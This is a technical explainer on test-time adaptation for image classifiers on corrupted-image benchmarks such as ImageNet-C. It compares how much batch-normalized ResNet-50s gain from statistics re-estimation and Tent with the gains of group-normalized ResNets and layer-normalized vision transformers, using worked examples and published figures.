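# Test-time adaptation on corrupted images: how far the gains depend on batch-normalized ResNets, compared with more robust pretrained backbones

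## What is test-time adaptation, and how are its gains on corrupted images measured?

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model using only the unlabeled data it receives in use. Image classifiers are usually tested on photographs that a program has corrupted with noise, blur, snow or heavy compression, and the reported gains can be large. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network often used as a baseline, and recomputed some of its stored averages on the corrupted images. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. When they did the same to a larger related network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, its error score barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6.

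An eleven-point gain therefore depends partly on the network being adapted. It is hard to judge how much from headline figures, because papers differ in which network they adapt, when they reset it and which score they report.

### The source model and the test stream

The source model is the network before any adaptation, and its accuracy on the shifted data is the baseline. "Backbone" means the network together with its weights and training recipe. Test images arrive in batches, and the test stream is the sequence of those batches.

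Test-time adaptation leaves the original training unchanged. Test-time training, an older related method, adds a side task to the original training, such as predicting the angle of a rotated image, so that the network can keep training on that task at test time. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *Tent*, where the method has access only to the model's parameters and the test images.

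An episodic protocol restores the source weights after every batch, so no batch affects the next. An online protocol keeps each update for later batches. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, used both protocols on corrupted ImageNet photographs to test Tent, a method that updates a few weights to make predictions more confident. Episodic adaptation reduced the error from a baseline of 82.4% to 70.3%, and online adaptation reduced it to 61.9%, so a good deal of the benefit came from accumulating updates across batches.

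Those figures are upper estimates, because Zhao and colleagues used oracle tuning, choosing the learning rate and the number of update steps with the test labels. Nobody who deploys a model has those labels. On images with Gaussian noise from a smaller benchmark, Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7% depending on which values in their grid were used for those two settings.

*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines online adaptation as a setting in which the model processes each batch once, predicts promptly, and returns to its source weights when the corruption changes. Continual adaptation omits this reset. Offline adaptation removes the single-pass limit, so the model updates on the whole test set before predicting. Most headline gains are also measured under favorable conditions, with one corruption at a time, large batches and shuffled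 classes. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these conditions with the messier data of real use.

### What each normalization layer averages

Inside a classifier an image becomes an array of numbers, one for each channel (the output of one learned filter) at each position. Normalization layers rescale these numbers between one stage of the network and the next. Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, wrote the common layers as one computation:

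$$y_i=\gamma\,\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}+\beta,\qquad \mu_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S_i}x_k,\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S_i}(x_k-\mu_i)^2+\epsilon}$$

Here $x_i$ is one number in the array, $S_i$ is the set of $m$ numbers whose mean and standard deviation are used to normalize $x_i$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are weights that the network learns for each channel. The layers differ in which numbers $S_i$ contains. In the table, $N$ marks the image, $C$ the channel, $P$ the position and $g(C)$ the channel's group.

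| Layer | The set $S_i$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization (BN) | $\{k: k_C=i_C\}$ | one channel, all images, all positions |
| Group normalization (GN) | $\{k: k_N=i_N,\ g(k_C)=g(i_C)\}$ | one image, one group of channels, all positions |
| Layer normalization (LN), whole image | $\{k: k_N=i_N\}$ | one image, all channels, all positions |
| Layer normalization (LN), transformers | $\{k: k_N=i_N,\ k_P=i_P\}$ | one image, one position, all channels |

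Layer normalization (LN) has two rows because the name covers two computations. A transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token, and its LN layers normalize each token separately. Turner (2023), in *An Introduction to Transformers*, prefers to call this "token normalization", because in convolutional networks "layer normalization" sometimes refers to pooling statistics over the whole image.

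We can illustrate the difference with a small array of two images, each with two positions and four channels. GN groups channels 1 and 2 together and channels 3 and 4 together.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, position 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Image A, position 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Image B, position 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Image B, position 2 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

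For the 1 in the top left corner, BN averages the column (1, 3, 8, 12), giving a mean of 6. GN averages the block that image A fills under channels 1 and 2 (1, 3, 3, 5), for a mean of 3. A transformer's LN averages the row (1, 3, 4, 8), for a mean of 4, while LN over the whole image averages all eight numbers of image A, for a mean of 5. Adding 10 to every number of image B raises the BN mean to 11, even though image A has not changed, and leaves the other means the same. GN and LN are batch-agnostic, meaning that their output for an image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

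BN computes means and variances over the batch only during training. A deployed classifier may receive a single image, so at test time BN uses running averages of these statistics saved from training, which stay fixed whatever the input. GN and LN don't store statistics because they compute them from each image during both training and testing.

Suppose the array above came from training, so that the stored BN mean for channel 1 is 6, and a corruption then adds 10 to every number. Adding a constant leaves the standard deviations unchanged. The corner value is now 11. BN subtracts the stored 6 and gets +5, where in training it got −5. GN computes a new mean of 13 and gets −2, the same as before. Real corruptions shift some channels more than others, so part of the shift gets through GN and LN as well.

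A model's architecture usually determines its normalization layer. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that BN has been used mainly in convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, while LN is standard in transformers. The vision transformer (ViT), the transformer versions of CLIP (a model trained on images paired with text) and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, all use LN. GN is less common. Wu and He introduced it for training with very small batches, where BN's averages become unreliable. With ordinary batches, a ResNet-50 had only slightly higher error on clean ImageNet photographs with GN (24.1%) than with BN (23.6%).

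Niu and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with batch normalization (BN), a ResNet-50 with group normalization (GN) and a ViT-Base with layer normalization (LN). *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) still used the GN and LN models for its ImageNet-C tests. Comparing the three networks does not cleanly isolate the effect of normalization. A difference between the two ResNets may plausibly come from the normalization layer, because they share an architecture, but a ViT differs from a ResNet in nearly every respect.

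### Re-estimating statistics and minimizing entropy

Statistics re-estimation replaces the numbers stored in BN layers with ones computed on test images. It needs no loss function and no gradient. Schneider and colleagues blend the training statistics (subscript $s$) with the test statistics (subscript $t$):

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n},\qquad \mu_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

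The test statistics have weight $w$ in the blend. The number of test images is $n$, and $N$ sets the weight of the training statistics, as though they came from $N$ images. A very large $N$ gives back the source model, and $N=0$ discards the training statistics. In the worked example, the test mean of channel 1 is 16. With $N=0$, the layer subtracts 16 from 11 and passes on −5 again, which undoes the corruption completely.

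Re-estimation doesn't work on a GN or LN network, because there is no stored mean to replace. The GN layer in the example had already computed its 13 from the corrupted image, so computing it again returns 13. Other methods without gradients do work on LN networks. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) re-centers the feature vectors of the test images at the origin, which raised a ViT-Base's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 55.6% to 59.2% with a single batch of 64 images. *Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) describes another method, FOA, which shifts a network's activations toward statistics from the source data and tunes an extra input with a gradient-free search.

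Entropy minimization does change weights by gradient descent. Tent is the standard version, and its loss is the Shannon entropy of the model's prediction,

$$H(\hat y)=-\sum_c p(\hat y_c)\log p(\hat y_c),$$

averaged over the batch, where $p(\hat y_c)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. With two classes, a prediction of 60% against 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% against 10% has 0.33. Lowering the loss therefore means making predictions more confident. No label enters the formula, so a confident mistake scores as well as a confident correct answer. The case for it is empirical: Wang and colleagues found on corrupted images that predictions with lower entropy were more often right.

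Each step of Tent begins with a forward pass, which produces the predictions for the current batch and, in a BN network, re-estimates the statistics on that batch. A backward pass then computes how the entropy changes with every $\gamma$ and $\beta$, and the method moves them a little way downhill:

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\gamma},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial\beta},$$

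with learning rate $\eta$. All other weights stay frozen, and the scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters. Since the predictions are already out by the time the update happens, it helps only the next batch. Tent also relies on having a batch. For a single image the loss has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on whichever class is already ahead, and sharing the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ across many images makes that shortcut harder to take. It does not rule out collapse, in which the model comes to predict one or a few classes for everything.

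GN and LN layers also have scales and shifts, so Tent runs as easily on a ViT as on a ResNet. On a BN network, Tent re-estimates the normalization statistics and minimizes entropy, while on a GN or LN network it only minimizes entropy. The gains from Tent reported in two papers can therefore come from different interventions.

### ImageNet-C and its scores

Nearly all of these numbers come from benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built. For ImageNet-C they took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes, and applied 15 corruptions to them:

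- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and altered brightness
- altered contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption is applied at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The networks being tested are not supposed to have trained on these corruptions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions and severities to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes.

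The simplest score is plain accuracy or error. Many adaptation papers report it at severity 5 only, averaged over the 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed the mean corruption error, or mCE, in which $E_{s,c}$ is a network's error on corruption $c$ at severity $s$:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{100}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The divisor is the error of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Dividing by it keeps the hard corruptions from dominating the average. Suppose a network averages 40% error on both fog and brightness, and AlexNet averages 80% on fog and 50% on brightness. As percentages, the ratios are 50 and 80, so the mCE over these two corruptions is 65, while the plain average error is 40%. Lower is better, AlexNet scores 100, and worse networks score above 100.

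An mCE is therefore not a percentage of images. The unadapted ResNet-50 of Schneider and colleagues misclassified 60.8% of corrupted images and had an mCE of 76.7. In the same experiment, adaptation lowered its mCE by 14.5 points and raised its accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. The AlexNet error rates used as the divisor can also vary. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports that research groups have prepared the benchmark in slightly different ways, and it identifies the source of the AlexNet figures it uses.

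mCE is also not comparable with an error rate at severity 5, because it averages over all five severities and the milder ones lower it. Plain error rates may also cover different severities, even within a single paper. Wang and colleagues averaged over all severities for ImageNet-C but used only the highest for CIFAR-10-C. The gap between the 82.4% baseline error of Zhao and colleagues and the 60.8% above is about what one would expect if the first figure covers only the highest severity and the second covers all five.

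That leaves the gain itself, which has two common definitions. With $a_0$ for accuracy before adaptation and $a_1$ for accuracy after it,

$$\text{absolute gain}=a_1-a_0,\qquad \text{relative error reduction}=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}.$$

Absolute gain is the increase in accuracy, in percentage points. Relative error reduction is the share of the source model's errors that adaptation removes. The two measures can rank networks differently. If adaptation raises a weak network's accuracy from 40% to 50%, the gain is 10 points, and the network makes 10 fewer errors per hundred images out of 60, a reduction of about 17%. If it raises a strong network's accuracy from 70% to 76%, the gain is only 6 points, but errors fall by 6 out of 30, or 20%.

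## Why does a batch-normalized ResNet-50 gain so much from adaptation?

A ResNet-50 with batch normalization normalizes corrupted images using means and variances stored from clean ones. This mismatch shifts activations away from the values that later layers received in training. Re-estimating the statistics from the corrupted images corrects part of the shift without changing any weights. In two sets of experiments at the highest corruption severity, re-estimation supplied 43% and 61% of the improvement that the best online methods achieved. The rest came from methods that also update weights by gradient descent.

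### How a corruption upsets one channel

Suppose a channel's activations, the numbers that enter its BN layer, had mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images. A corruption that reduces contrast could raise the mean to 1.2 and shrink the variance to 0.25. The standard deviation would then be 0.5, so an activation of 1.7 would lie one standard deviation above the new mean.

With the stored statistics, BN subtracts 0, divides by 1 and passes on 1.7. With the test statistics it passes on (1.7 − 1.2)/0.5 = 1.0, which is what an activation one standard deviation above average gave in training. The blending formula of Schneider and colleagues lands in between. Suppose the training statistics count as $N=16$ images and there are $n=48$ test images, so that the test statistics have weight 48/64 = 0.75. Then

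$$\mu_{\text{new}}=0.25\cdot 0+0.75\cdot 1.2=0.9,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=0.25\cdot 1+0.75\cdot 0.25=0.4375,$$

$$\frac{1.7-0.9}{\sqrt{0.4375}}\approx 1.21.$$

Many BN layers in a ResNet-50 feed directly into a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a channel's activations follow a bell curve and the learned scale and shift are 1 and 0. On clean images, half of the normalized activations are negative, so the ReLU sets half of them to zero. On corrupted images with the stored statistics, zero lies 2.4 standard deviations below the mean, so fewer than 1% of the activations are negative and the channel responds almost everywhere instead of only to particular parts of particular images.

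| Statistics used | Mean subtracted | Divided by | 1.7 becomes | Share set to zero by the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 0.8% |
| Blended | 0.9 | 0.66 | 1.21 | 27% |
| Test | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% |

The next layer computes weighted sums of many such channels, so its activations also shift and no longer match its stored statistics. This error can build up across the 53 BN layers of a ResNet-50.

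An experiment in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) shows this accumulation. They used test statistics in only the last BN layer of a ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10 images. The network did noticeably worse on CIFAR-10-C than with no correction, because by the last layer the activations were already distorted in ways that a new mean and variance couldn't undo.

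### Evidence that stale statistics cause errors

Nado and colleagues also recorded the output of each BN layer in the ResNet-20. With the stored statistics, activations on corrupted images spread outside the range of the training activations. With statistics from the test images, they returned to roughly the same range and shape as in training. Across corruptions and severities, a larger gap between training and test activations in the second-to-last layer went with worse predictions. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from a small network and 32-by-32-pixel images, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C may behave differently.

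For the ResNet-50 itself, Schneider and colleagues measured how far the statistics move. They used the Wasserstein distance, which for two bell curves is

$$W=\sqrt{(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2+(\sigma_s-\sigma_t)^2},$$

and they divided by the source standard deviation so that channels with large numbers wouldn't dominate. In the worked example the distance between the stored and the test statistics is $\sqrt{1.2^2+0.5^2}=1.3$. Blending reduces it to about 0.34.

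This distance, averaged over the network's layers, rose with the classification error, and the relation was nearly linear within each category of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital). For each category, a line was fitted to the five severities of one extra corruption, such as speckle noise, and used to predict the error on the category's other corruptions. The predictions missed by an average of 5.8 percentage points for noise and 7.0 for digital corruptions, but by about 11 for blur and weather. On average, they were too low in all four categories.

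This correlation alone is weak evidence of a cause, because a severe corruption both shifts the statistics and destroys image detail, and the lost detail could explain the errors. A reversed experiment by Schneider and colleagues separates the two effects. They gave the ResNet-50 statistics from corrupted images and then tested it on clean ones. Its error rose from the normal 23.9% to an average of 43.7% with statistics from weather corruptions, 46.2% with digital corruptions, 57.1% with blur and 93.6% with noise. The images were intact and the weights were unchanged, so the wrong statistics caused the extra errors. The effect may differ in size when clean statistics are applied to corrupted images, because dividing clean activations by a noisy standard deviation distorts them differently than the reverse.

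A small batch of test images gives usable statistics, even though it shows only a few of the 1,000 classes, because the statistics depend more on the corruption than on what the images show. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the statistics of different batches in a randomly chosen layer of a ResNet-50. Two clean batches with different images had similar means and variances, as did two batches with Gaussian noise. A clean batch and a noisy batch differed more, even when they contained the same photographs.

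An experiment by Nado and colleagues is consistent with this. Performance fell only slightly when they computed statistics on the first batch of 500 images with a given corruption and reused them for all later batches. The statistics have to match the corruption, but they can come from images other than those being classified.

By the same reasoning, adaptation should not help where there is no systematic shift. Schneider and colleagues found no benefit on clean ImageNet images or on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs chosen to resemble the original test set. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics on ImageNet-V2 lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3%. The stored statistics were still accurate there, and re-estimation replaced them with noisier ones.

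### How much re-estimation recovers

For their main result, Schneider and colleagues used the ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of trained networks. For each corruption and severity, they replaced the stored statistics entirely ($N=0$) with ones computed on all 50,000 images, then classified the same images. The mCE fell from 76.7 to 62.2. Nado and colleagues reached 60.3 with a ResNet-50 they trained themselves.

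The benefit was largest for noise. Averaged over severities, the error of the torchvision network changed as follows.

| Corruptions | Error before | Error after | Reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 73.3% | 58.4% | 14.9 |
| Digital | 54.4% | 41.5% | 12.8 |
| Weather | 53.9% | 43.8% | 10.0 |
| Blur | 64.9% | 55.7% | 9.2 |

Adaptation does not require 50,000 images. With $N=0$, about eight images were enough to beat the unadapted network, and 32 gave most of the benefit. Benz and colleagues used 32 images throughout and lowered the mCE of the same network to 64.9. The weight given to the stored statistics matters mainly when there are few test images, as these mCE values from Schneider and colleagues show. The unadapted network scores 76.7.

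| Test images ($n$) | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

With one image and $N=1$, that image counts for half of the blend, and the ResNet-50 does worse than AlexNet. With $N=16$, the same single image already brings an improvement of five points. Schneider and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which each test image gives one independent draw from a bell curve. If $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^{*2}$ are the true mean and variance under the corruption, the expected squared error of the blended mean is

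$$\left(\frac{N}{N+n}\right)^2(\mu_s-\mu^*)^2+\frac{n}{(N+n)^2}\,\sigma^{*2}.$$

The left term is the remaining error from the outdated stored mean, and it grows with $N$. The right term is sampling noise, which shrinks as $N$ grows. In the worked channel, with a shift of 1.2 and one test image, the error is 0.25 at $N=0$ and 1.28 at $N=16$, so discarding the stored mean would be better. If the corruption had moved the mean by only 0.1, the errors would be 0.25 and 0.01, and keeping the stored mean would be far better. The same $N$ applies to every channel and every severity, which is why an intermediate value works best when images are scarce. The variance must also be estimated, and one draw gives no information about it.

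#### Is ResNet-50 a special case?

Re-estimation helps batch-normalized networks generally. Schneider and colleagues applied it to 25 torchvision models, including VGG, DenseNet, MobileNet and Inception networks, using 2,000 images at a time and $N=0$. Every family improved, typically by about 10 points of mCE. Networks trained with strong augmentation often improved too. The ResNet-50 improved by 14.5 points, more than the deeper ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which started from an mCE of about 69 and improved by 9.9 and 11.3 points.

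The accuracy figures of Benz and colleagues, all with 32 images for re-estimation, suggest that a low baseline has something to do with it.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Absolute gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32.9% | 41.8% | 8.9 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 35.4% | 45.5% | 10.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 39.2% | 48.7% | 9.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 46.3% | 51.7% | 5.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 47.1% | 53.9% | 6.8 |
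| DenseNet-161 | 47.6% | 54.7% | 7.1 |

The three networks that started below 40% accuracy gained 9 or 10 points, and the three that started above 46% gained 5 to 7. But Benz and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to small images in 100 classes. A ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 44.5%, while a much larger wide ResNet's rose from 53.0% to 65.3%. A low baseline leaves more errors to remove, but re-estimating the normalization statistics removes only the errors caused by stale ones. A small network may also have learned features that don't survive corruption, which new statistics can't fix.

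Outdated normalization statistics explain only part of the ResNet-50's loss of accuracy. Corruption raises its error from 23.9% to 60.8%, an increase of 36.9 points, and full re-estimation recovers 11.5 of those points, or 31%. Networks with GN or no normalization layers also lose accuracy on corrupted images, although they have no stored statistics, which also points to other causes. Schneider and colleagues conclude that shifts in means and variances can explain most of the loss. That seems too strong, since more than two thirds of the loss they measured remains after re-estimation has corrected the mean and variance of every channel. Their results better support a narrower claim, that images the network classifies correctly only after re-estimation must still have contained features it could use, because re-estimation changes no weights.

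### Repair of statistics and further learning

To see how much methods such as Tent owe to re-estimation and how much to their weight updates, we can compare three error rates for the same network: unadapted, with re-estimation only, and with the best online method. The share that comes from repairing the statistics is

$$\frac{\text{unadapted error}-\text{error after re-estimation}}{\text{unadapted error}-\text{error after the best method}}.$$

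Zhao and colleagues report all three for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The best method they tested was SAR, a relative of Tent that skips images with very uncertain predictions and favors weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. Figures in *Un-mixing Test-time Adaptation under Heterogeneous Data Streams* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) allow the same comparison. Two methods tied for the lowest error in that paper. One was the paper's own method, FreDA, which groups images by fine texture and adapts a separate copy of the model to each group. The other was ETA, an older method that updates only on images with confident and non-redundant predictions.

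| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C, severity 5 | Zhao and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted error | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| Error after re-estimation | 72.3% | 68.6% |
| Error with the best online method | 59.1% | 60.2% |
| Gain from re-estimation | 10.1 points | 13.4 points |
| Further gain | 13.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Share from re-estimation | 43% | 61% |

Differences between the two protocols might seem to explain the gap between 43% and 61%. Zhao and colleagues used oracle tuning, which selects hyperparameters using the test labels. This favors methods that learn, because re-estimation with $N=0$ has no learning rate or number of steps to tune. Su and colleagues used existing configurations and ran the 15 corruptions one after another, with no signal to the model when the corruption changed.

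Yet these differences had little effect on the best methods' errors, which are only 1.1 points apart. The unadapted errors are even closer. Most of the disagreement comes from the error after re-estimation, which was 72.3% for Zhao and colleagues and 68.6% in the other case. If Zhao and colleagues had also measured 68.6%, their share would have been 59%.

The cause of that 3.7-point difference is unclear. Running the corruptions in sequence shouldn't affect re-estimation, because each batch gets fresh statistics. Batch size probably doesn't explain it either, since both groups appear to have used batches of 64 images. The baselines differ by 0.4 points, possibly because the trained weights or image preparation differed, but that small gap is weak evidence that such differences caused the much larger one after re-estimation. Treating 43% and 61% as a rough range is safer than preferring either.

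The share also depends on which method the comparison ends with. If online Tent replaces the best method, the share rises to 49% for Zhao and colleagues and 69% for Su and colleagues. With episodic Tent, it is 83% for Zhao and colleagues. Re-estimation, unlike gradient learning, gives its full benefit on the first batch.

#### Why the two parts are not independent

Repairing the statistics and learning new scales and shifts interact, so subtracting one error from another doesn't cleanly separate their contributions. *Test-time Batch Normalization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows this by running Tent on CIFAR-10-C with a network whose unadapted error was 11.2%. When Tent updated the scales and shifts but kept the stored statistics, the error rose to 17.7%. With test statistics, Tent lowered the error from 10.9% to 9.2%.

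In that experiment, re-estimation alone added just 0.3 points. That is 15% of the gain by the subtraction method, but there was no gain without re-estimation.

Better-centered activations are one reason. Another lies in how the gradient passes backward through a BN layer. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output $y_i$. With stored statistics, the mean and standard deviation are constants, and the gradient with respect to the input $x_i$ is simply $g_i\,\gamma/\sigma_s$. With test statistics, the mean and standard deviation depend on every image in the batch, which adds two terms:

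$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma_t}\left(g_i-\overline{g}-\hat x_i\,\overline{g\hat x}\right),\qquad \hat x_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

where the bars are averages over the batch and all positions. The subtracted terms remove any part of the gradient that would move all activations of the channel up together or stretch them all by the same factor. Entropy minimization can easily go wrong in those directions, because inflating every activation can make predictions more confident without making them more accurate.

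Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping the test statistics but treating them as constants in the backward pass. Tent then lowered the error only to 10.3%, losing most of its 1.7-point improvement. Most of that improvement therefore depended on the extra gradient terms, which arise only when a network normalizes with the current batch.

#### What the further gain may consist of

Re-estimation gives every channel the same mean and variance as in training, whether or not the channel still carries useful information. Suppose a channel detects fine edges, and a blur removes most of them and reduces the channel's variance from 1 to 0.05. Normalizing with test statistics then multiplies what remains by about 4.5. If that is mostly noise, the next layer receives noise as large as the signal was in training. A gradient step on $\gamma$ can scale such a channel down, which re-estimation cannot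 do.

Means and variances also do not capture how channels vary together. Nado and colleagues found that re-estimating the means and variances in the ResNet-20 brought these joint patterns closer to those of the training images but did not make them match. Gradient updates to one layer's scales and shifts change the mix of channels that reaches the next layer, so they can in principle correct some of the remaining difference. This may plausibly explain the further gain, but none of these experiments isolates the effect.

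Batch normalization accounts for only part of the ResNet-50's gain. At severity 5, 10 to 13 points come from replacing the stored statistics, which a GN or LN network cannot do. The other 8 to 13 points come from the kind of updates that such a network can also make. Tent could therefore still improve GN and LN networks, although the size of the gain may differ in a network that starts with fewer errors and computes its gradients without the batch.

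## How robust are the unadapted alternatives, and why do their reported baselines disagree?

Networks without batch normalization usually make fewer errors on corrupted images than a standard ResNet-50. The advantage is about four points when little besides the normalization differs, and 12 points or more between publicly available networks, which also differ in training recipe and data. For ViT-B/16, the most common vision transformer in this literature, published baselines at the highest severity range from 29.9% to about 55.5%, and both figures come from the same checkpoint.

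### ResNets trained without batch normalization

The most controlled evidence comes from Schneider and colleagues, who trained ResNets of three depths with GN and with Fixup. Fixup is a way of setting a network's initial weights so that it can train without normalization layers. After 100 epochs (passes through the training images), the Fixup ResNet-50 had an error of 24.2% on clean photographs, against 23.9% for the BN network. Their mCE values, where lower is better, were:

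| Depth | Fixup | GN | BN, stored statistics | BN, re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | 72.0 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 62.2 |
| 101 layers | 68.2 | 67.6 | 69.0 | 59.1 |
| 152 layers | 67.6 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 58.0 |

ResNets with group normalization (GN) had a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than unadapted ResNets with batch normalization (BN), by 4.3 points at 50 layers, 1.4 at 101 and 3.9 at 152. Depth mattered more, since going from 50 to 152 layers lowered the mCE by about 7 points with either kind of normalization. Re-estimating the BN statistics gave the lowest mCE at every depth, 7 to 10 points below GN. All the networks were trained on the same images, but the comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the BN ResNet-50 came from torchvision.

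Schneider and colleagues conclude that networks without BN still suffer the shift in activations, but that their parameters now absorb it, which makes it harder to fix. The second half of this is a slightly odd way to put it, since the parameters don't change when a corrupted image arrives. It also draws too sharp a line between the two kinds of network. With stored statistics, a BN layer computes

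$$y=\frac{\gamma}{\sigma_s}\,x+\left(\beta-\frac{\gamma\mu_s}{\sigma_s}\right),$$

which only multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. A Fixup network also consists of fixed weighted sums and ReLUs. Neither network responds to a shift in the statistics of its input, so the 4.7-point difference between them at 50 layers has to come from the weights that training produced. What sets the BN network apart is that it has stored statistics for re-estimation to replace.

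GN adjusts to each image, but it can still fail to remove a shift. In the earlier worked example, GN normalizes channels 1 and 2 of image A as one group, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A corruption might add 4 to channel 1 in every image and leave channel 2 unchanged.

| | Channel 1 before GN | Channel 2 before GN | Channel 1 after GN | Channel 2 after GN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
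| Clean | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | −1.41, 0 | 0, 1.41 |
| Corrupted | 5, 7 | 3, 5 | 0, 1.41 | −1.41, 0 |

The group has mean 0 and variance 1 in both rows, but the two channels have swapped values, so the next layer receives the wrong pattern. BN with re-estimated statistics would subtract an extra 4 from channel 1 alone and restore the clean output.

There is some direct evidence that this happens in real networks. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) examines the final features of a GN ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise. One of its measures, called inequity, averages the features of a batch and passes that average through the classifier. If $p'$ is the resulting prediction over $K$ classes, then

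$$I=\log K+\sum_{c}p'_c\log p'_c.$$

A network with no bias toward particular classes should give every class the same probability for the average image, so that $I=0$. With 1,000 classes, a prediction that puts all the probability on one class gives $I=6.9$. A second measure, redundancy, adds up the squared correlations between different features. Before any adaptation, both measures rose steadily across the five severities. So the corruption does move the average features of a GN network, but it is unclear how many errors this causes. The reversed experiment that settled the question for BN has no equivalent here, because GN stores no statistics to swap.

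Schneider and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50s where a batch has no single shift to correct. They shuffled the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, and they used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects that differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once. ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, has a more systematic shift. The classification errors were:

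| ResNet-50 | Shuffled ImageNet-C | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN, stored statistics | 61.1% | 78.2% | 63.8% |
| BN, re-estimated statistics | 60.9% | 76.0% | 59.9% |
| GN | 57.3% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| Fixup | 56.8% | 71.5% | 65.0% |

On the shuffled images, re-estimation gained almost nothing, and GN and Fixup came out about four points ahead. This is consistent with the idea that adapted BN does better on the ordinary benchmark because it can estimate a shift that many images share. The result also suggests that GN's per-image statistics contribute little to its advantage at this depth, since Fixup has no such statistics and did equally well. These findings may not generalize, since the Fixup network did worse than unadapted BN on ImageNet-R.

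### Three public networks and their recipes

Most adaptation papers do not train their own source models. Niu and colleagues downloaded theirs from torchvision and from timm, another public library of image models. On ImageNet-C the unadapted networks had these accuracies:

| Network | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, BN | 39.7% | 18.0% | torchvision's original weights, ImageNet only |
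| ResNet-50, GN | 54.0% | 30.6% | timm's "a1h2" weights, ImageNet only |
| ViT-Base, LN | 53.8% | 29.9% | "AugReg" weights, ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet |

The models differ in training recipe as well as in normalization, so the first column alone doesn't establish that BN is fragile and that GN and LN are robust. The GN file belongs to a timm release labeled "rsb", after *ResNet Strikes Back*, a 2021 paper that retrained ordinary ResNets with longer schedules and heavier augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The ViT file's name indicates that the model was trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million images, with a medium level of augmentation, then fine-tuned for 20,000 steps on the usual 1,000 classes.

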